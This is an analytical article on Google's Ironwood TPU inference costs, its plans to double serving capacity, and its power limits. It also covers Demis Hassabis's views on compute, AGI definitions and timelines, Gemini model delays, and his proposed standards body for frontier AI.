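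SemiAnalysis published the first outside inference results for Ironwood in September 2026. Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight Chinese model, on Ironwood and Nvidia's B200 and B300, using 8-bit numbers on all three chips. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The main measure was cost per million tokens at a given speed for each user. The speed has to be fixed because a provider can usually get more total output from a chip by serving each user more slowly.

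| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a 20-second median response | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |

The article's headline figure, up to 50% better performance per dollar, comes from the slowest setting, 20 tokens a second. At that setting, Ironwood processed 5% more tokens than the B200, but 50.4% more per dollar. Most of the advantage therefore comes from SemiAnalysis's estimates of what each chip costs to own and run. The two percentages imply that an hour on a B200 costs about 43% more than an hour on Ironwood. At most other settings, Ironwood was no faster than Nvidia's chips. It still processed more tokens per dollar because it cost less, except in a small part of the range where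 the B200 processed more per dollar.

These figures are based on the price a customer would pay. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates Google's own cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, which raises the TPU's advantage over the B200 from 50.4% to 76.7%. The higher figure is closer to Google's advantage when it runs Gemini, though Gemini may run better or worse on the chip than Qwen does.

The comparison left out some of Nvidia's strengths. Ironwood has no hardware for 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia's chips keep their lead when they use 4-bit numbers, at some loss of quality. Nvidia's larger GB300 system can also process prompts on one set of chips and generate answers on another. Google does this internally, but its software for customers wasn't ready. With this method, the GB300 system had about a 30% advantage per dollar over Ironwood at medium response times. At the setting used for the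 headline figure, Ironwood users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

Google was using Qwen3.5 as the first model for its new software, which was still in private testing. Google's engineers wrote many of the improvements, and some of the tuning was specifically for SemiAnalysis's benchmark. The results are good evidence of what Ironwood can do after experts have worked on one model, but a customer with a different model, especially one that fits the array badly, could easily do worse.

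### Doubling capacity every six months

In November 2025 Vahdat told staff that Google had to double its serving capacity every six months to reach "the next 1000x in four to five years". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported this in *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity*, citing CNBC's account of the meeting. Doubling every six months gives 256-fold growth in four years and 1,024-fold in five, so that pace takes five years to reach the target. Reaching it in four would require doubling about every 4.8 months.

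Google can't do this by buying more of the same machines, since capacity has to grow fourfold every year. Its spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the growth would come from more efficient hardware, software and models, as well as new investment. Vahdat told Sequoia that software probably contributes at least as much as hardware. If half of each year's doublings come from software and models, they have to double output every year. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 80% more inference per dollar for 8i than for Ironwood. If Google could match that best case every year, the sum would look like this:

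| | Each year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 4× | 1,024× |
| Software and models | 2× | 32× |
| Better chips, per dollar | 1.8× | 19× |
| More equipment | 1.1× | 1.7× |

The target looks achievable on these assumptions, but it depends heavily on software. If software and models improved output by only 30% a year, Google would need almost 15 times as much equipment after five years.

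Several techniques get more output from the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so the large model reads its weights once for several tokens. Better memory scheduling also helps. Ibarra and colleagues report that one such change made a small model generate text 49% faster.

So far, Google seems to be keeping up. The 78% cut in Gemini's unit serving cost in 2025 was enough by itself to offset that year's fourfold growth. Traffic through Google's programming interface roughly tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and July 2026, which is about what doubling every six months would produce. But the interface carries only part of Google's traffic, and early savings are often the easiest. Newer models may also need more computing per token.

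### Power

Vahdat has given two answers about what limits Google most. In spring 2026 Shayle Kann of Latitude Media asked him to rank power, chips and labor, and he wouldn't. "At 10:00 AM, it's labor, at noon, it's power", he said, and by 2:00 PM it was chips. Kann then asked what he would do if Pichai told him to spend $300 billion in a year, and Vahdat said he would have to expand all three. In the later Sequoia interview he called power the most fundamental constraint, because Google seemed to know how to solve the other problems in time. Both answers can be true if all three are equally scarce this year but power stays scarce for longer.

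The growth target shows why he might think so. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to twice the performance per watt for the eighth generation. If chips doubled their performance per watt every year and software also doubled output every year, Google could reach its target without using more power for inference. If the chips' performance per watt rose by 50% a year instead, Google would need about four times as much power after five years.

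Google prefers to take power from the grid. Vahdat said that a data center generating all its own electricity would need about twice the generating capacity to be more than 99.99% reliable, whereas a utility can share its spare capacity among many customers. Google builds its own supply when the utility can't provide enough power in time. If Google needs a gigawatt and the utility can provide only 700 megawatts that year, Google might cover the gap with solar panels and batteries.

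By March 2026 Google had also agreed to cut its power demand by up to a gigawatt in total when local grids are under most strain. Utilities then don't have to build as much capacity for the worst week of the year, and Google can get more power the rest of the time. To make the cuts, Google's software has to select which jobs to pause or move elsewhere, and Vahdat thinks the industry has invested too little in that kind of control.

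Some of Google's own teams accept less reliable service for the same reason. Vahdat said that when he offers them a choice between 99.99% availability and twice the capacity at 99%, they very often take the capacity, even though 99% allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year. When they do, Google gets one of the doublings it needs, but it can't repeat the trade every six months.

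## What Hassabis says about compute, scaling and AGI dates

Google DeepMind gets priority in using the computing capacity that Vahdat's organization builds. Hassabis, who ran the lab until August 2026, has often explained why it needs so much. He says that compute is the biggest bottleneck in AI, that labs should scale up today's models as far as they can, and that AGI may still take a research breakthrough or two. He can sound like a believer in scaling or a skeptic, depending on whether the second or third claim is taken alone.

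### Compute as a workbench

When asked about bottlenecks in an April 2026 interview on the podcast 20VC, published as *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said, "I think compute is the big one". He said that larger models trained with more compute are more capable, and that researchers also need compute for experiments. "The cloud is our workbench", he said. Researchers have to test a new algorithm at a reasonable scale, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in the main one.

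To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the final training run of a model takes 100 units of compute and a convincing test of one idea takes 1. A lab that tests 300 ideas uses three times as much compute on experiments as on the final run. If it hires more researchers and tests more ideas, it needs more chips even if its models stay the same size.

### Scaling and the missing breakthroughs

At an Axios conference in December 2025, Hassabis said of scaling current systems that "we must push that to the maximum". He expected scaled-up models to be at least a key component of AGI and said "it could be the entirety of the AGI system", according to The Hans India's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI*. But in the same conversation, reported in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he guessed that AGI would also take "one or two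 more big breakthroughs". He meant advances as large as the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system.

By April he was a little less sure that anything was missing, giving it "a 50/50 chance", and said that whatever was missing would be built on top of today's models rather than replace them. He also said that the returns from scaling were smaller than at the start, when each generation almost doubled in performance, but "still very substantial". In May he told Axios that he had grown more confident that the industry had found the right technical path (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

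He has been fairly specific about what current systems lack:

- **Continual learning.** A model learns little after its developers finish training it. Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that this problem "has not been cracked yet". He thinks a solution might resemble sleep, when the brain replays the day's memories and works some of them into what it already knows.
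- **Memory.** Models keep everything relevant in a long context window, the text they can take in at once. He calls this "a bit brute force".
- **Planning.** They are poor at plans that stretch over years and break down into smaller plans.
- **Consistency.** He calls them "jagged intelligences" because they can do something very hard and then fail at something elementary when the question is worded differently.
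- **Original questions.** At Davos in January 2026 he said that coming up with a hypothesis was much harder than solving an existing problem, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

Hassabis's three claims are more consistent than they first appear. If AGI needs new ideas, and researchers can only test ideas at scale, a lab short of compute will find fewer of them. The argument also favors Google, which has many chips and a large research staff. Hassabis said in April that labs able to invent new algorithms would pull ahead, and that Google's research groups had produced about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI.

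### What Kaplan's figures add

Better evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Google's competitor Anthropic. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same amount of compute, had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan said that public estimates had typically been too high. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

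For a company of Google's size, 10^26 operations isn't very much. One full Ironwood pod, with a peak of 42.5 exaflops, could finish a training run of that size in about 68 days if the run used 8-bit numbers throughout and achieved 40% of that peak. Anthropic alone has planned to use up to a million TPUs, enough for more than 100 such pods.

Kaplan's account supports what Hassabis says about experiments more than what he says about scaling. If Gemini's training runs are similar in size to Claude's, one final run uses only a small part of Google's capacity, and the shortage comes from everything else the company wants to do, including research and serving users. But Google may train larger models than Anthropic, and Kaplan's figures don't show how much better Claude would be with ten times the compute.

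### Gemini 3.5 Pro's delays

Plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a good model on time, as Google's delays in 2026 show. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May and promised it for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. By August, according to Nolan, it had missed three deadlines. Google released three smaller Flash models in the meantime.

Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for not making coding a priority. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Its rivals were working on coding and on agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Some company sources told Axios that low morale was part of the problem. Google's spokesperson admitted to Nolan that the models needed to improve at coding and agentic work, and said teams were focused on it.

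The neglect probably did more damage than one weak benchmark score, because a lab with weaker coding models gets less help from them in building its next model. Hassabis said in April that the leading labs were pulling away partly because of such help from coding and math tools. In May he called this "soft self-improvement": the systems weren't improving on their own, but coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

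Dan Shipper, chief executive of the AI subscription company Every, thought the delay reflected Hassabis's priorities. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that Hassabis considered other research, such as world models, more important to his long-term goal than coding. World models simulate how an environment changes as someone acts in it. Hassabis did say in April that AGI might need them, but Shipper doesn't work at Google, and the engineers' explanation was about search and chat.

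DeepMind may still have had less compute than it wanted, but more chips would have helped little with coding if the lab had used them for something else.

### How Gemini 4 compares

Google seems to have skipped Gemini 3.5 Pro. On September 30, 2026, it introduced Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, called it Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months. Argon scored 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, 23 points more than the previous such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, but used less than half as many tokens per task as Argon.

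Gemini 4 Carbon followed on October 28 and took first place with 59 points on a new version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It had the best score on four of the nine tests, but didn't lead in coding or office work. It held first place for about three weeks at most. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), dated November 18, ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third with 61 points, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

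The change in coding is larger. In August the cofounder of Artificial Analysis had told Nolan that Google was significantly behind on coding agents. In November Neon scored about the same as two of Anthropic's best models, at a much lower price:

| Model | Coding agent score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

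These are the prices customers pay, so they don't show that Neon needs less computing. It used about 15% more output tokens per task than Carbon on the Intelligence Index, and was cheaper only because Google charged less per token. A company that makes its own chips can afford lower prices more easily than one that rents them.

Google therefore recovered quickly once coding had what one engineer called "big focus". Some of the recovery must have started before the leadership change, since Google said in the summer that it had begun training Gemini 4.

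### What he means by AGI

Hassabis measures AGI against the full range of human cognitive abilities because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. At Davos he said his definition also included physical AI, such as working robots.

Because Hassabis's definition requires every ability, AGI arrives only when AI gains the last one. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do all office work by 2028, robots to match people by 2032, and AI to produce original scientific theories by 2036. That forecast puts AGI in 2036 by Hassabis's definition, but in 2028 for someone who counts only office work.

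The World Economic Forum's council on AGI uses a looser working definition, which covers tasks in "a range of digital settings". Benjamin Larsen, who leads the council, said in early 2026 that some systems could already do such tasks to some extent. In October, 程 (2026) remarked in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that another company's AGI had arrived the month before, and that Hassabis must be on a different timeline.

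His "Einstein test" makes the standard more concrete. 程 dates the test to February 2026 and says developers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1901, then see whether it could come up with Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity, by itself. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes a version with knowledge up to 1911, in which the system has to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

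Passing either version would be good evidence of original thinking, because the answer wouldn't be in the training data. A failure would be harder to interpret. There is far less text from before 1901 than modern models train on, so the system might fail for lack of data. Almost every human would fail too, so the test measures what the best human minds can do rather than ordinary intelligence.

### His forecasts

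News reports often describe a steady countdown from ten years to two. The original statements show less movement until October 2026:

| Date | Where | What he said | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Axios conference, San Francisco | "5 to 10 years away" | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos | "five to 10 years away" | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | 20VC podcast | "A very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
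| May 2026 (published in June) | Stanford | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
| July 2026 | His own essay | "Only a few short years away" | No date |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis's forecast changed mostly in wording between January and April, and his central estimate seems to have been around 2030 all along. At Davos, he stood by an earlier forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. That doesn't fit well with five to ten years, a range that begins in 2031. When 20VC asked him in April whether AGI was closer than he had thought, he answered "Not really". He said he and his co-founder Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that it would take about 20 years, and that they were "pretty much on track".

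At Stanford in May, in the week of Google's developer conference, Hassabis predicted AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year. Stanford published the conversation on June 18, but the forecast dates from May. The automated transcript that McDowell (2026) published has "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* correctly gives as 2030. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) says that he narrowed the window there to "three to five years", give or take a year, which is a fair conversion but not his wording.

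In July he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", which is compatible with either his May forecast or his October one. The essay also repeats his line that humanity is in "the foothills of the singularity". He told Axios in May that he chose such terms partly to provoke governments and economists into preparing, so the vaguer phrases are weaker evidence of his views than the dates.

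In October he did move the date closer, telling the Wall Street Journal "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He put AGI two to three years away, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) translates into 2028 or 2029. Part of the shorter countdown reflects the five months that had passed since Stanford, but the middle of his range also moved from 2030 to about spring 2029, and he no longer included 2031.

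His reasons for the October change are not entirely clear. In May he had pointed to agents becoming useful in people's work and to several technologies coming together sooner than he expected. 澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company, as one basis for the new forecast. But it describes funding, planned trials and better predictions about drug molecules, which are weak evidence about general intelligence. Under his strict definition, reaching AGI by 2028 or 2029 would require solving continual learning, planning, robotics and original science within about three years.

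### Earlier and later forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, based mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

Hassabis is more cautious about that kind of acceleration. At Davos he said that AI could probably improve itself in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers quickly. In the natural sciences, checking an answer may require an experiment, and robotics also involves hardware that takes time to build and test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was on stage with him, expected AGI sooner and thought they disagreed mainly about how fast AI would take over the coding needed to build better AI.

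The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates than Hassabis's. The survey asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly nonphysical occupation, assuming that this happens in the 21st century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. The gap of about 20 years is hard to explain by a stricter definition, because the question leaves out most physical work, which Hassabis includes. Timing may explain some of it, since the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's models came out, but the panelists probably also disagree with Hassabis about how quickly AI will master the hardest parts of each job.

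### A standards body and a slower pace

If AGI is that close, there is little time to agree on rules for it. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. It would be modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates American securities brokers under government oversight. Industry would pay most of the cost, including the compute for testing.

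The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, labs would voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

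Hassabis wanted the watchdog working before the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He said that the other lab leaders agreed at a high level. A week later, Kahn (2026) reported growing support for the idea in *A FINRA for AI?*. The watchdog could be busy. Google alone released four models in seven weeks, and if each had needed a 30-day review, the testers would often have had two at once.

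In October Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". He had made a similar point at Stanford before he published the July plan, so the remark was not necessarily a retreat from it. He said at Stanford that rules written two years earlier would already be out of date, so regulation has to change as fast as the technology. The plan is meant to keep up by updating the tests every few months.

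Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Hassabis also backed Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. In August, Hassabis had written to staff that AGI felt "close at hand", and Pichai wrote the same day that "we have to accelerate all this work". Google has kept expanding, and Alphabet still plans to raise its spending again in 2027.

Hassabis says labs don't slow down by themselves because they are in a prisoners' dilemma. If two labs both take an extra month to test their models, both are safer and neither loses ground. But if only one waits, the other gets the customers, so each has a reason to release early whatever the other does. At Stanford he said "a defector has some advantage", and that competition between the US and China adds a second race. He would have preferred to build AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took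 ten years longer. At Davos he said a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination".

This is a reasonable explanation of why Google doesn't pause alone. It also means a lab leader gives up little by supporting a slowdown until somebody organizes one. Google could keep building data centers during a slowdown in frontier training, since much of their capacity serves users and cloud customers. But the same TPUs can train larger models, and Hassabis doesn't seem to have explained publicly how Alphabet's growing budget fits with the slower pace he supports.
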